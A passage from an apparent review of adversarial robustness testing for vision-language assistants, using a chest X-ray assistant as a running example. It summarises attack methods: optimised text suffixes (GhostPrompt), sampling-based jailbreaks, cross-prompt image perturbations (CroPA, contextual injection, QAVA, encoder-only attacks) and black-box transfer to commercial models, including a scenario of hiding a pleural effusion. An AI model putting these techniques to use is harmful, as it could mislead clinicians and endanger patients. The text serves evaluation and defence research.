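The other kind of search keeps the user's question and adds text to it, with little or no concern for whether the text makes sense. In *GhostPrompt*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for one piece of added text that would make a model give a preset reply whatever the image. They imagine an attacker who posts a prompt template containing this text online for other people to copy and use with their own pictures.

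The search has full access to the model's parameters. It maximizes the probability of the preset reply and practices on images altered to make its task harder. The researchers then tested the result on photographs from two standard collections, COCO and ImageNet, that the search had not used. They also ran eight other searches, including several well-known attacks on language models. These are the success rates on COCO when the preset reply was "I'm sorry":

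| Model | Weakest of the eight other searches | Strongest of the eight | GhostPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 33% | 46% | 62% |
| BLIP-2 | 32% | 41% | 60% |
| InstructBLIP | 29% | 35% | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23% | 28% | 32% |

The rates on ImageNet were nearly the same. For the preset reply "Yes", GhostPrompt's success rate was as high as 64%, but that figure is harder to interpret because some of the questions ask whether an object is in the picture. A model may answer "yes" to these without any attack, but it is much less likely to answer "I'm sorry".

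All four models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The differences between the columns are more useful. A tester who had only the weakest search would have reported that attacks succeed against MiniGPT-4 33% of the time, when the true figure for this kind of attack was at least 62%. Even 62% may not be the limit. LLaVA's lower rate may mean that it is more robust, or that this search works less well on it.

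GhostPrompt also measures something different from the robot studies. A doctor who asks about a pleural effusion will never add a string of unrelated words by accident, so these rates don't measure how often honest rewording causes errors. They matter if an attacker can get text into the prompt.

### When a search finds nothing

One repeatable failure within the rules proves a weakness, no matter how the tester found it. If the system's behavior is partly random, the proof is statistical, as with the 3 successes in 50 for "turn on the stove".

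A search that finds no wording that makes the assistant fail shows only that this search, with this budget, found none. If 300 independently drawn wordings produced no failures, that would justify a 1% upper limit on the failure rate. The same result from 300 search attempts doesn't, because each wording is chosen based on earlier results, so the attempts aren't an independent sample.

The tester may also have tried each wording too few times. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 requests. When they took one answer to each, always using the most probable token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, with the wording unchanged, 74% got at least one harmful answer. A search that tries each wording once can therefore miss one that fails regularly, and testers can overlook this risk if the deployed assistant picks its tokens at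 random but the tested one doesn't.

Or the system may not be using the words at all. Srikanth and colleagues left out one group of robot tasks after finding that the models solved them from the image alone, which was possible because each starting scene went with only one task. Watts and Cui cite earlier work in which neither paraphrased nor nonsensical instructions harmed a robot's performance. No search over wordings could make such a robot fail, but that doesn't make it robust. A simple control is to give the system a nonsense instruction and see whether its behavior changes.

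Only a proof that covers every permitted change of tokens could rule out the wordings that a search didn't try.

### What the tester should report

A search result depends so much on how hard the tester searched that the tester has to report the search budget. Watts and Cui's best-wording search on π0 used 48 instructions per task with 36 runs each, or 1,728 runs per task. Readers also need to know how many comparisons the researchers made in total and whether they measured the selected wordings again.

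The search's level of access to the model matters as much as the number of attempts. GhostPrompt was a white-box search, while the robot searches were black-box and used only whether the robot succeeded. A thousand attempts can be a much harder test with white-box access than without it.

If the system has a defence, the report should state whether the search took it into account. Zeng and colleagues found that a filter that blocks improbable text reduced GhostPrompt's success rate on MiniGPT-4 to 12.7%, but the rate rose to 45.9% when they modified the attack to get past the filter. They also retrained the model on examples of the attack, which lowered the success rate from about 60% to 20% but reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from about 92% to 65%. A new search aimed at the retrained model might succeed more often, so the 20% isn't an upper limit. Watts and Cui's remedy, which rewrites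 each instruction according to a list of rules before the robot receives it, improved π0's success by 16–27% in relative terms. They measured this on fixed sets of instructions, so nobody yet knows how well it would work against a search for wordings that the rules handle badly.

Finally, someone has to check that the failing wordings still mean the same thing as the original question. This matters more for a search than for a random sample, because a search that rewards failure will favor any wording whose meaning has shifted enough to change the correct answer. Judging naturalness, as in Srikanth and colleagues' user study, isn't enough, because "Can pleural effusion be ruled out?" sounds natural but reverses the question.

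For the X-ray assistant, a useful report might read: "We tried 200 rewordings of each of 400 questions. We could see the assistant's answers but not its parameters, and we designed the search to get past its input filter. We found repeatable failures on 74 questions. Two radiologists, who did not know which wordings had failed, confirmed that the rewording kept the meaning for 61 of those questions." A hospital can conclude from this that at least 61 of the 400 questions have a wording that changes the assistant's answer, but not that the other 339 are safe.

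## Does an image altered to fool one question also fool others?

An attacker who alters a chest X-ray usually can't control what the doctor will ask about it. Rewording the question protects the doctor only if the alteration fails on prompts that the attacker didn't use.

*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the study of cross-prompt transfer, which is whether an image altered to fool a model on one prompt also fools it on others. Images made with one prompt rarely fooled the model on other prompts, but images made with several prompts often did. Later studies have used the paper's method, the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), as a baseline. They find that it transfers better than simpler methods, but report different results for how well.

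### Three ways to make the image

The attacker chooses a target answer T, such as "unknown", that the assistant should give whatever the user asks. Let L(f(x + δ, t), T) be the loss, a number that is small when the model considers T a likely answer to prompt t about the altered image x + δ. Luo and colleagues compare three ways of choosing δ:

- *One prompt:* minimize L(f(x + δ, t), T) for a single prompt t.
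- *Several prompts:* minimize the sum of L(f(x + δ, tᵢ), T) over prompts t₁, …, tₖ.
- *CroPA:* find min over δ, max over η, of L(f(x + δ, t + η), T), again using several prompts. Here η is a change to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model.

At each step, CroPA picks one of the prompts at random and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that makes T more likely, without exceeding the pixel budget. Every few steps, it also shifts the prompt's vectors in the direction that makes T *less* likely. The pixel changes therefore have to make T likely despite the changes to the prompt. Once the image is finished, the attacker discards η, and the test uses ordinary typed prompts.

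To see why this widens transfer, suppose an attacker has two candidate images. Image A has a loss of 0.1 on the attacker's prompt, but 2.0 if the prompt's vectors shift a little. Image B has a loss of 0.3 in both cases. The one-prompt method selects A because 0.1 is less than 0.3. CroPA compares the worst cases, 2.0 and 0.3, and selects B. Another user's question will have different vectors from the attacker's, so B is more likely to work on it.

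CroPA is a heuristic and doesn't guarantee success on any particular wording. When Luo and colleagues looked up the real token closest to each shifted vector, they always got the original token back, so CroPA optimizes the image against inputs that no user could type.

### How well the images transferred

Luo and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo-9B (an open version of Flamingo), BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, all from 2023. They had full access to each model and altered photographs from the COCO collection by at most 16 grey levels per pixel (16/255). Their main target answer was "unknown". Each attempt paired one altered image with one prompt, and it succeeded only if the model's output matched the target exactly. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded.

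These are the rates for two of the models, using ten prompts for the "several" and CroPA columns:

| Prompts in the test | Flamingo, one | Flamingo, several | Flamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, one | BLIP-2, several | BLIP-2, CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 24% | 67% | 92% | 24% | 68% | 86% |
| Questions written for the image | 39% | 86% | 98% | 34% | 81% | 90% |
| Requests for a label | 21% | 64% | 70% | 45% | 68% | 82% |
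| Requests for a caption | 5% | 31% | 34% | 32% | 67% | 84% |
| Average | 22% | 62% | 74% | 34% | 71% | 86% |

CroPA also had the highest average on InstructBLIP.

Most of the benefit of extra prompts comes from the first ten. With the "several prompts" method on Flamingo, the average rose from 22% with one prompt to 56% with five and 62% with ten, but was 60% with a hundred. CroPA kept improving slightly between ten and a hundred prompts, from 74% to 77% on Flamingo and from 86% to 92% on BLIP-2. CroPA also helped with only one prompt, reaching 60% on BLIP-2, about as high as the simpler method with five.

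On Flamingo, halving the pixel budget from 16 grey levels to 8 reduced CroPA's average from 74% to 45%, while doubling it to 32 added only one percentage point.

The target answer also affects how often an attack succeeds. CroPA's average success rate on Flamingo was 55% for "not sure" and 87% for "metaphor", and neither the length nor the meaning of the target explained the differences. A tester who tried only "not sure" would have concluded that the model was much more robust than it is.

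### Did the result hold up?

In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments using the original code, which they had to debug for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. Their averages for "unknown" on Flamingo were 29% with one prompt, 61% with several and 77% with CroPA, close to the original 22%, 62% and 74%.

The CroPA paper reports that its attack transfers across prompts for a range of target answers, outperforms the other methods for any number of prompts, improves with more search steps, and keeps its lead when the prompt includes two extra images as examples.

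The last two claims held up less well than the others. More steps raised the average success rate, but the rates for individual groups of prompts were unstable. Adding the example images reduced CroPA's success on caption requests from 42% to 3%, whereas Luo and colleagues had found a drop from 34% to 26%. CroPA still had the higher average, but it is more sensitive to the surrounding context than the original results suggest.

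Mittal and colleagues also gave the search a better starting point. They used an image generator to draw a picture of the target text, then altered the photograph so that the image encoder's output resembled its output for that picture. CroPA started from this alteration instead of from random noise. On BLIP-2, this raised the average from 84% to 93% for "bomb", from 82% to 88% for "very good" and from 85% to 93% for "too late".

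The reported gain for "unknown", from 77% to 90%, is larger but probably a mistake. The 77% and its breakdown by task match the study's own Flamingo results to four decimal places, so the comparison seems to mix two models. Luo and colleagues reported 86% for CroPA on BLIP-2, which would make the gain about 4 points instead of 13. The baseline for "I am sorry" has the same problem.

The study also tests LLaVA, another open model, but with images made on other models. CroPA images made on BLIP-2 changed LLaVA's output 30% of the time, which is evidence about transfer between models rather than between prompts.

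Altering 50 images with CroPA took over six hours on a GPU with 48 GB of memory, or about seven minutes per image. The better starting point added 20 to 25 seconds per image. An attacker altering one picture can easily spend that long, but a tester checking 1,000 X-rays would need about 120 hours for each setting.

### Planting the target before the answer starts

In *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (2024), Yang, Tang and colleagues noticed that images altered with CroPA often keep traces of the original content. In one example, they altered a photograph of a horse to make BLIP-2 answer "poison", and the model wrote that the horse was eating the poison.

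Their alternative is called contextual injection. A language model computes a probability for the next token at every position in its input, including the positions of the visual tokens and the prompt. Contextual injection alters the image so that the target becomes likely at those positions as well as in the answer. It minimizes

L = α[βLᵥ + (1 − β)Lₜ] + (1 − α)Lₒ

where Lᵥ, Lₜ and Lₒ are the losses at the visual tokens, the prompt and the output. Yang and colleagues set α and β to 0.6, which gives the three losses weights of 0.36, 0.24 and 0.40.

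They tested the method with CroPA's list of prompts and the same pixel budget, but with a wider range of targets, including "dog", "virus" and "yes":

| Model | One prompt | Several prompts | CroPA | Contextual injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 37.0% | 47.1% | 67.5% | 83.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 28.3% | 38.6% | 40.5% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.9% | 26.3% | 33.9% | 59.1% |

Both kinds of injection were necessary. On BLIP-2, using only the visual positions gave 48.7% and using only the text positions gave 44.7%, both well below CroPA's result.

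Mittal and colleagues found the opposite ranking. For the target "bomb" on BLIP-2, they report success rates of 84% for CroPA and 42% for contextual injection, whereas Yang and colleagues report 71% and 94%. The two groups may have counted successes differently. Yang and colleagues describe a success only as misleading the model, and one of their showcase examples for the target "dog" is the answer "A dog in this image", which would fail an exact-match test. But a difference in counting would not easily reverse the ranking, so it seems more likely that each group got weaker results from the other's method than its inventors did.

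CroPA's results also vary between studies. For "unknown" on BLIP-2, its average success rate is 86% in the original study and 56% in Yang and colleagues' study. As with the searches for bad wordings, a low success rate may mean only that the attack was poorly tuned.

### Rewordings or different questions?

"Cross-prompt" covers two kinds of transfer, which matter differently to a doctor. In *paraphrase transfer*, an image altered to make the model answer "Is there a pleural effusion?" wrongly also makes it answer a rewording wrongly, such as "Can you see a pleural effusion?" In *question transfer*, the image also causes a wrong answer to a different question, such as "Is the heart enlarged?"

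The prompts in Luo and colleagues' appendix fall roughly into these two types. Their general questions ask about different things, such as cutlery, bicycles, shadows or the number of doors. Their label requests mostly reword a single task, as in "Tag this image with its most relevant keyword" and "Choose a single word that encapsulates the image's content." The caption requests are also mostly rewordings of one another.

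They are loose rewordings, though. For example, "If this image were in a store, which aisle would it belong to?" counts as a label request but has a different correct answer. The general questions do include strict paraphrases, such as "Are there toys in the image?" and "Are toys present in this image?", but the published rates are averages over the whole group.

In these results, altered images don't consistently transfer better among rewordings than among different questions. With CroPA on Flamingo, the different questions had higher success rates (92% and 98%) than the rewordings (70% for labels and 34% for captions). On BLIP-2, the success rates for all four groups were within 8 points of one another. When Yang and colleagues ran CroPA on BLIP-2, the rewordings had higher rates, with 83% for labels and 72% for captions, compared with 48% for questions.

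These rates can't isolate the effect of rewording, because the groups also differ in the kind of answer they require. When Luo and colleagues changed the target from "unknown" to "I am sorry", CroPA's rate on Flamingo's captions rose from 34% to 72%, while the rate for general questions barely changed. The rates are also grouped by task, not by how closely each test prompt resembles the prompts used to make the image. Measuring paraphrase transfer would require making an image with one question and testing it on rewordings of that question.

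In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on question transfer. To protect people's privacy, they altered photographs so that BLIP-2 would answer "Unknown" to questions about private details, such as the number on a credit card. They used 200 photographs and wrote ten questions for each of 24 kinds of private information. They also tested 190 general questions from CroPA's list to see whether the protected photographs remained useful.

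Two of their baselines made the altered images with privacy questions only:

| Method | Privacy questions answered "Unknown" | General questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Several prompts | 84.0% | 18.0% |
| CroPA | 91.3% | 44.7% |

Transfer to other privacy questions was therefore much stronger than transfer to unrelated ones. The test included the 20% of privacy questions used in the search, but this makes little difference, because even if CroPA succeeded on all of those, it must have succeeded on at least 89% of the rest. CroPA also affected more than twice as many unrelated questions as the simpler method, which fits the idea that pushing against the prompts widens transfer.

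The 18% and 45% figures are rough because Bai and colleagues counted a general answer as unchanged if an automated similarity score exceeded 0.9. Such scores compare words by the contexts in which they occur, so "yes" and "no" may score as similar, which would hide some reversals. A harmless change of phrasing could also count as a changed answer.

Their own method controls transfer deliberately, making "Unknown" likely for privacy questions while keeping the original answers to general ones. On BLIP-2, it produced "Unknown" for 93.0% of the privacy questions and preserved 92.4% of the general answers. An attacker could use the same technique to hide a pleural effusion while leaving most other answers about the X-ray intact. A hospital that checked the file with a few general questions would probably miss the change.

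Attacks can also transfer from question answering to other tasks. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) gives examples in which one altered image changes a model's caption, its label for a region, and its attempts to locate and detect objects. These examples show that such transfer is possible, but not how common it is.

### What counts as a success?

Most of the rates above are for targeted attacks, which succeed only if the output matches the attacker's target. If the target is "unknown" and the assistant gives a different wrong answer, the attempt counts as a failure even though the user has been misled.

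The usual criterion for untargeted attacks is loose. Luo and colleagues count any output that differs from the output for the clean image, so changing "a dog on a beach" to "a dog at the beach" counts as a success. By this criterion, images made with one prompt and images made with a hundred both succeeded on 76% of caption requests. Since the extra prompts made no difference, much of the 76% may reflect how easily a caption's exact wording changes.

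Bai and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested whether ordinary image processing, such as rotating or brightening the picture, would disable the attacks. The untargeted success rate was 100% in every case because the processing itself changed the outputs. But after rotation, CroPA images made with privacy questions produced the target only 52% of the time, a weakening that the untargeted rate alone would not show.

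For any set of altered images, the share of changed decisions lies between the two rates, as long as the clean images don't already produce the target. This is because answering "unknown" instead of "yes" is a changed decision, and any changed decision is also a changed text. Before any processing, the two rates for these CroPA images were 91.3% and 92.5%, so the choice of criterion hardly mattered. After rotation they were 52% and 100%, so the share of changed decisions could be anywhere in that range.

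Targeted success rates can also be too high when the target is a common answer, such as GhostPrompt's "Yes". Yang and colleagues report that, with one-prompt images on BLIP-2, the target "yes" succeeded on 39% of questions but only 9% of label requests and 4% of caption requests. For nearly all of their other targets, questions had the lowest rate.

### A transfer rate with a control

A fair test of transfer has to separate the effect of the alteration from the mistakes and flips that already occur on clean images.

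Let x be the clean image, x′ the altered image, q the question used to make it and t a new question. Let a_q and a_t be the correct answers, which are the same if t is a paraphrase of q. The tester keeps only the images that meet three conditions:

1. The assistant answers q correctly on the clean image: A(f(x, q)) = a_q.
2. It answers t correctly on the clean image: A(f(x, t)) = a_t.
3. The alteration fools it on q: A(f(x′, q)) ≠ a_q.

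The *controlled transfer rate* is the share of these images whose alteration also fools the assistant on t, meaning that A(f(x′, t)) ≠ a_t.

Suppose a tester alters 100 X-rays to fool "Is there a pleural effusion?" and then asks "Does the image demonstrate fluid in the pleural space?" These made-up results show the difference the conditions make:

| X-rays | Number | Wrong answers to the new question on the altered image |
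|---|---|---|
| Both questions right on the clean image, original question fooled | 60 | 21 |
| Both questions right on the clean image, original question not fooled | 10 | 1 |
| At least one question wrong on the clean image | 30 | 26 |
| Total | 100 | 48 |

A simple count gives a transfer rate of 48%, but 26 of the 48 errors are on X-rays that the assistant couldn't read reliably before the attack. Controlling for this, the rate is 21 out of 60, or 35%. In the other 39 cases, the doctor's rewording happened to defeat the attack.

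The third condition prevents the opposite mistake. When an image altered using one prompt succeeds on only 24% of other questions, the alteration may work well on the question it was made for but fail to transfer, or it may never have worked at all. The average success rate doesn't distinguish these cases.

We can also replace the attacker's alteration with random noise of the same maximum size. If the noise causes wrong answers to the new question on 3 of the 60 X-rays, then 5% of such images fail under any disturbance of that size. We can attribute the remaining failures, about 30 percentage points, to the attacker's choice of pattern.

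The tester should report how many images met the conditions, because the controlled rate applies only to those. With 21 failures out of 60, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 48%. Asking more questions about the same images doesn't narrow it much, because answers about the same image tend to fail together. According to Bai and colleagues, earlier studies, including those by Luo and colleagues and Mittal and colleagues, typically used 50 images. Luo and colleagues give margins of about one percentage point, but these measure variation between repeated runs, so they are little help in estimating how the rates would change with different photographs.

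None of these studies reports a controlled rate, and all of them, including the one published in October 2026, used models from 2023. For the X-ray assistant, a tester would need to calculate the rate separately for paraphrases of the attacker's question and for questions about other findings.

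## Why do some altered images work across questions, and how far do they reach?

The main explanation for cross-prompt transfer is that many assistants compute visual tokens independently of the question, so the language model answers every question from the same damaged encoding of the image.

Transfer isn't guaranteed, though, because different questions depend on different parts of the encoding. Suppose an encoding consists of two numbers, z₁ for signs of fluid and z₂ for heart size, and the assistant answers "yes" when a question's score is positive. The clean X-ray has the encoding (2, 2), alteration A changes it to (−1, 2), and alteration B changes it to (−1, −1):

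| Question | Score | Clean | Alteration A | Alteration B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a pleural effusion?" | z₁ | 2 (yes) | −1 (no) | −1 (no) |
| "Can you see a pleural effusion?" | 0.9z₁ + 0.3z₂ | 2.4 (yes) | −0.3 (no) | −1.2 (no) |
| "Is the heart enlarged?" | z₂ | 2 (yes) | 2 (yes) | −1 (no) |

Alteration A transfers to the paraphrase but not to the question about the heart, while B transfers to both. If A had lowered z₁ only to −0.5, the first question would still get the wrong answer, but the paraphrase would score 0.15 and get the right one. Real encodings contain thousands of numbers, and language models don't combine them with fixed weights. Still, the example suggests that an attack on one question should transfer best to its close paraphrases, and an attack on the whole encoding should reach more questions.

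### Attacking the encoder alone

If damage to the encoding is enough, an attacker shouldn't need a question at all. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tested this in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* by searching for alterations δ to an image x using only the image encoder E. For untargeted attacks, they maximized the mean squared difference between E(x + δ) and E(x). For targeted attacks, they picked a second image x′ at random and minimized the difference between E(x + δ) and E(x′). If these two encodings matched exactly, the assistant would answer every question as if it were looking at x′.

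They altered 1,000 photographs and asked each model for a one-sentence description. A judge model then decided whether the description had changed (untargeted) or matched the second picture (targeted). These are the success rates at the smallest budget, about 13 grey levels per pixel:

| Model | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26% |
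| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2% |

An encoding is easy to ruin but much harder to replace with a chosen one. Quadrupling the budget raised Qwen's targeted rate to 25% but left Phi's at about 2%.

The attack also takes little compute. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of these models' parameters. On Qwen, altering an image took about 100 seconds, whereas a search through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. An attacker who knows only that a hospital's assistant uses a public encoder may therefore know enough to attack it.

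These results fit the encoder explanation, but they don't measure transfer across questions, because Zini and colleagues always made the same request. The experiment also has no comparison with random noise of the same size, so we can't tell how many descriptions would have changed anyway.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked versions of LLaVA through the whole model, including the language model, and then compared the visual features of the altered and clean images. With the standard encoder, CLIP, the two sets of features had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 (1 means they point in the same direction). The damage was therefore already present before the language model received the features. In their most robust system, the similarity was about 0.95.

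They also tried to make the rest of the model resist attacks by training the connector and language model on altered images while leaving the CLIP encoder unchanged. Average accuracy on questions about clean images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strongest attack stayed at zero. The same training helped when they started with an encoder that others had already trained to resist attacks, raising accuracy under the strongest attack from 25.9% to 30.2%.

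Adding a second encoder didn't solve the problem either, because the attacker needed to damage only the weaker of the two encodings. With a robust encoder alone, the assistant scored 75.6 under attack on CIDEr, which measures how much its captions overlap with captions written by people. When Malik and colleagues added CLIP, the score fell to 10.9, close to the 8.4 for CLIP alone.

One of their tests comes close to rewording. After altering the images, they kept the request for a caption but added a warning that someone might have tampered with the picture, or put a random string or sentence before the request. The attacker didn't know about these additions, yet they improved the captions only marginally with the standard encoder. This supports the view that changing the prompt does little to repair a badly damaged encoding. But the test covered a narrow set of changes, so it doesn't show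 how often an ordinary paraphrase of a yes-or-no question would help.

### When the question shapes the image features

Some assistants use the question while they process the image. In InstructBLIP, the encoder turns the image into 257 vectors. A small network called a Q-Former then condenses them into 32, guided by the question. The language model therefore receives different visual features for different questions.

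InstructBLIP's Q-Former uses the question to select image features, so transfer should be weak on this model if it required identical features for every question. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, CroPA did succeed less often on InstructBLIP than on BLIP-2, but it succeeded even less often on LLaVA, whose visual tokens don't depend on the question. Using the question to select features is evidently not a reliable defence, because the Q-Former still has to work with whatever the image encoder produces.

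*QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), short for "query-agnostic visual attack", presents an attack on this kind of model that works without knowing what users will ask. Let q = Q(E(x), t) be the Q-Former's output for the clean image and q′ = Q(E(x + δ), t) its output for the altered one. QAVA chooses δ to maximize the mean squared difference between q and q′, summed over a few questions drawn at random from a collection of 214,354. These questions usually have nothing to do with the picture.

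The researchers tested it on 32 photographs with 50 questions each, using a budget of 8 grey levels. The scores below are for InstructBLIP with the Vicuna-7B language model. The score is a form of accuracy that compares each answer with those of ten people, so a lower score means a stronger attack:

| Part of the model attacked | Questions used to make the image | Score on all 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
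| None | None | 78.0 |
| Whole model | One of the 50 test questions | 57.1 |
| Whole model | 25 random questions | 54.5 |
| Whole model | All 50 test questions | 42.4 |
| Q-Former output (QAVA) | One random question | 45.7 |
| Q-Former output (QAVA) | Ten random questions | 44.9 |
| Q-Former output (QAVA) | All 50 test questions | 44.4 |

Knowing the user's questions makes a 12-point difference for the whole-model attack but almost none for QAVA, which works nearly as well with one irrelevant question as with ten. With ten random questions, QAVA comes within 2.5 points of the whole-model attack that used every test question, and it takes about 5% as long.

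A larger test gave a similar result, using 8,000 image-question pairs from VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people. The model scored 33.1 on unaltered images, 10.5 when the attacker knew the exact question, and 10.7 with QAVA.

QAVA also made captions worse, although its search for altered images used only questions. It lowered InstructBLIP's CIDEr score from 160.5 to 16.9, while a whole-model attack that used the same number of random questions lowered it to 71.4.

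Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no plausible explanation for why irrelevant questions work. The encoder explanation is a plausible one. The pixels can affect the Q-Former's output only through E(x + δ), so a search for the largest possible change probably damages information that the Q-Former uses for many questions. This would also explain why adding more questions hardly helps. To test this, researchers could attack the encoder alone and compare the effects on the same 50 questions.

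QAVA also has limits. On two of the eight models tested, both versions of BLIP-2, the whole-model attack with random questions did more damage than QAVA. Scores on yes-or-no questions fell only from 94.3 to 73.8, while scores on open questions, such as "What color is the car?", fell from 67.0 to 22.1. This is partly because a model that can no longer process the picture will still get many yes-or-no answers right by chance. Our X-ray assistant answers mostly yes-or-no questions, so the damage would be harder to notice than the overall score suggests.

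### Transfer that follows meaning

Bai and colleagues made privacy-protecting images that block over 90% of private questions while preserving over 90% of general answers. Questions therefore don't all share one damaged encoding and depend on it in the same way, because an alteration would then break either all of them or none.

The search for such an image alternates between private and general questions. For private questions, it shifts both the pixels and the question's vectors, as CroPA does. For general questions, it shifts the pixels to preserve the model's answer for the clean image. The search rejects a shift to a private question's vectors if a simple classifier no longer labels the question as private.

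In a version with equal numbers of updates for the two goals, removing this check reduced the success rate on private questions from 80.6% to 71.5% and the share of preserved general answers from 95.5% to 61.7%. Without the check, the search probably drifts toward vectors that resemble general questions, and training on them spreads the attack to those questions as well.

The search used only 20% of the private questions and 5% of the general ones. On the remaining questions, the method succeeded on at least 91% of the private ones and preserved the answers to at least 92% of the general ones. Bai and colleagues chose general questions that resembled the private ones in style, length and vocabulary, so the alteration is less likely to depend only on superficial differences between them.

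In the two-number example, an attacker can lower z₁ without changing z₂. A similarly selective change must be possible in a real encoding, which has many more numbers to adjust. How the alteration affects the language model's answer then depends on the question's subject.

However, the search used an average of two of the ten questions about each kind of private information, so an "unseen" test question was usually very similar to one the search had used. A few questions are even identical, such as "Can the expiration date be seen?", which is on the lists for both credit cards and passports. Some of the transfer is therefore closer to transfer between paraphrases than between different questions.

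The two groups are also easy to tell apart. The classifier can separate their vectors with nearly 100% accuracy, and the attack stopped improving once the classifier reached 90%. Pleural effusion and pneumothorax are much closer in meaning than credit cards and bicycles, and we don't know whether an attacker could separate them as accurately.

As with CroPA, the results depend on the target text. When "I am sorry" replaced "Unknown" as the target, the method succeeded on 98.5% of private questions and preserved 97.3% of general answers. With "metaphor", those rates were 35.5% and 80.0%.

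### Moving an altered image to another model

If the damage lies in the encoding, an altered image should fool other models with similar encoders and have less effect on models with different ones, whether or not the language models are the same.

Malik and colleagues tested the second prediction. They built four versions of LLaVA, each with the same language model as a starting point but a different encoder, and showed every version the images made to fool the others. FARE is a version of CLIP with extra training against attacks, while AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are large encoders trained from the start to resist them. These are the accuracies on everyday questions with a budget of 8 grey levels:

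| Images made to fool | Tested on CLIP | Tested on FARE | Tested on AdvXL-H | Tested on AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 75.7% | 66.7% | 66.4% | 68.0% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 66.3% | 65.8% | 67.7% |
| FARE | 44.5% | 22.6% | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| AdvXL-H | 73.5% | 62.6% | 30.4% | 62.4% |
| AdvXL-G | 70.9% | 63.4% | 60.6% | 35.3% |

Images made to fool the CLIP version more than halved its accuracy but barely affected the other three, even though all four share a language model. This may be partly because the robust encoders resist attacks in general. But CLIP doesn't, and images made to fool the AdvXL version lowered its accuracy by at most 5 points.

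The researchers also describe strong transfer within families of encoders, but their figures support this only in part. Images made against the FARE version worked on the CLIP version, but not the reverse. AdvXL-H images lowered the AdvXL-G version's score by 5.6 points and the unrelated FARE version's by 4.1, a difference too small to show a strong family effect. The language models also differed, because each was further trained with its own encoder.

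QAVA's results support the first prediction. The eight versions of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP have similar encoders but several different language models. Images made on the other seven reduced the score of InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B to between 43.4 and 48.1, about as low as the 44.9 for images made on that model. The QAVA images were much weaker against LLaVA, which has a quite different encoder. They reduced its score only from 78.3 to between 63.9 and 68.8, even with techniques added to improve transfer.

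QAVA's strong transfer between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP may not contradict Luo and colleagues' finding that CroPA succeeded only about 10% of the time when they moved images between two related models. QAVA is an untargeted attack, while CroPA's rate counts only exact matches with the target.

When Bai and colleagues moved their images from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP, the images still changed many answers but rarely produced the chosen one. On InstructBLIP, 53.8% of the answers to private questions changed, but only 9.6% changed to the target answer, "Unknown", compared with 93.0% on BLIP-2. The share of changed answers was lower on MiniGPT-4 (37.3%) and lowest on LLaVA (10.4%), which again fits the encoder explanation.

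To attack commercial assistants, attackers usually have to make the image on substitute models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that succeeds more often than an earlier one against Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, all released in 2025. *DART* (2026), another attack on closed models, learns how well images transfer between pairs of models and uses this to choose which public models to use as substitutes. That approach makes sense if transfer depends on how similar the models are.

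To learn whether an attack on a closed model works across phrasings, researchers must ask several questions about the same altered image. The QAVA and privacy experiments did this on open models, including after the images were transferred to another model. Malik and colleagues kept the question the same when they changed models in their transfer tests.

### Moving the alteration to another image

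So far, the attacker has searched for a new alteration for each picture. An attacker who has tampered with a scanner's software might instead want a single pattern δ to add to every X-ray.

When Luo and colleagues changed both the image and the prompt, the success rate of CroPA's patterns was near zero. This is expected under the encoder explanation, because CroPA adjusts δ so that E(x + δ) produces the target for one particular image x, and adding the same δ to another image gives a different encoding.

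An attacker who wants a pattern that works on many pictures has to include many pictures in the search. Researchers call the result a universal perturbation. Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) learned such patterns in *LAMP* for models that take several images at once, without access to the model under attack. Their attack extends to new images, but a pattern that works on many images with one question may still fail when the question changes.

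Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fit the Distribution*, address both changes together. They argue that earlier attacks fail on unseen pairs of images and prompts because the alterations are fitted too closely to particular ones. They report that their own method transfers well across a range of images and prompts. However, they aimed to make models produce harmful responses, which is different from making a model misread a picture. An alteration that weakens a model's tendency to refuse could work on many pictures without changing what the model identifies in any of them.

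For the X-ray assistant, a tester would have to try each pattern on new X-rays with the original question, on the original X-rays with new questions, and on new X-rays with new questions. Averaging the three results could hide the fact that a pattern works on every patient's X-ray but only for one wording.

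## What does a certificate guarantee when only the image may change?

The results on altered images so far come from attacks, not proofs. Randomized smoothing can prove, for one image and one prompt, that no image change below a certain size alters the decision. The proof applies to a system that votes over the assistant's answers to noisy copies of the image, not to the assistant on its own, and it covers only small changes.

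Seferis and colleagues adapted the method to multimodal assistants. They credit the underlying result to a 2019 paper on image classifiers by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

### From noisy copies to a radius

To certify an answer to "Is there a pleural effusion?", the tester follows these steps:

1. Make n copies of the X-ray and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
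2. Ask the assistant the same question about each copy and record "yes" or "no".
3. Count the votes for the more common answer.
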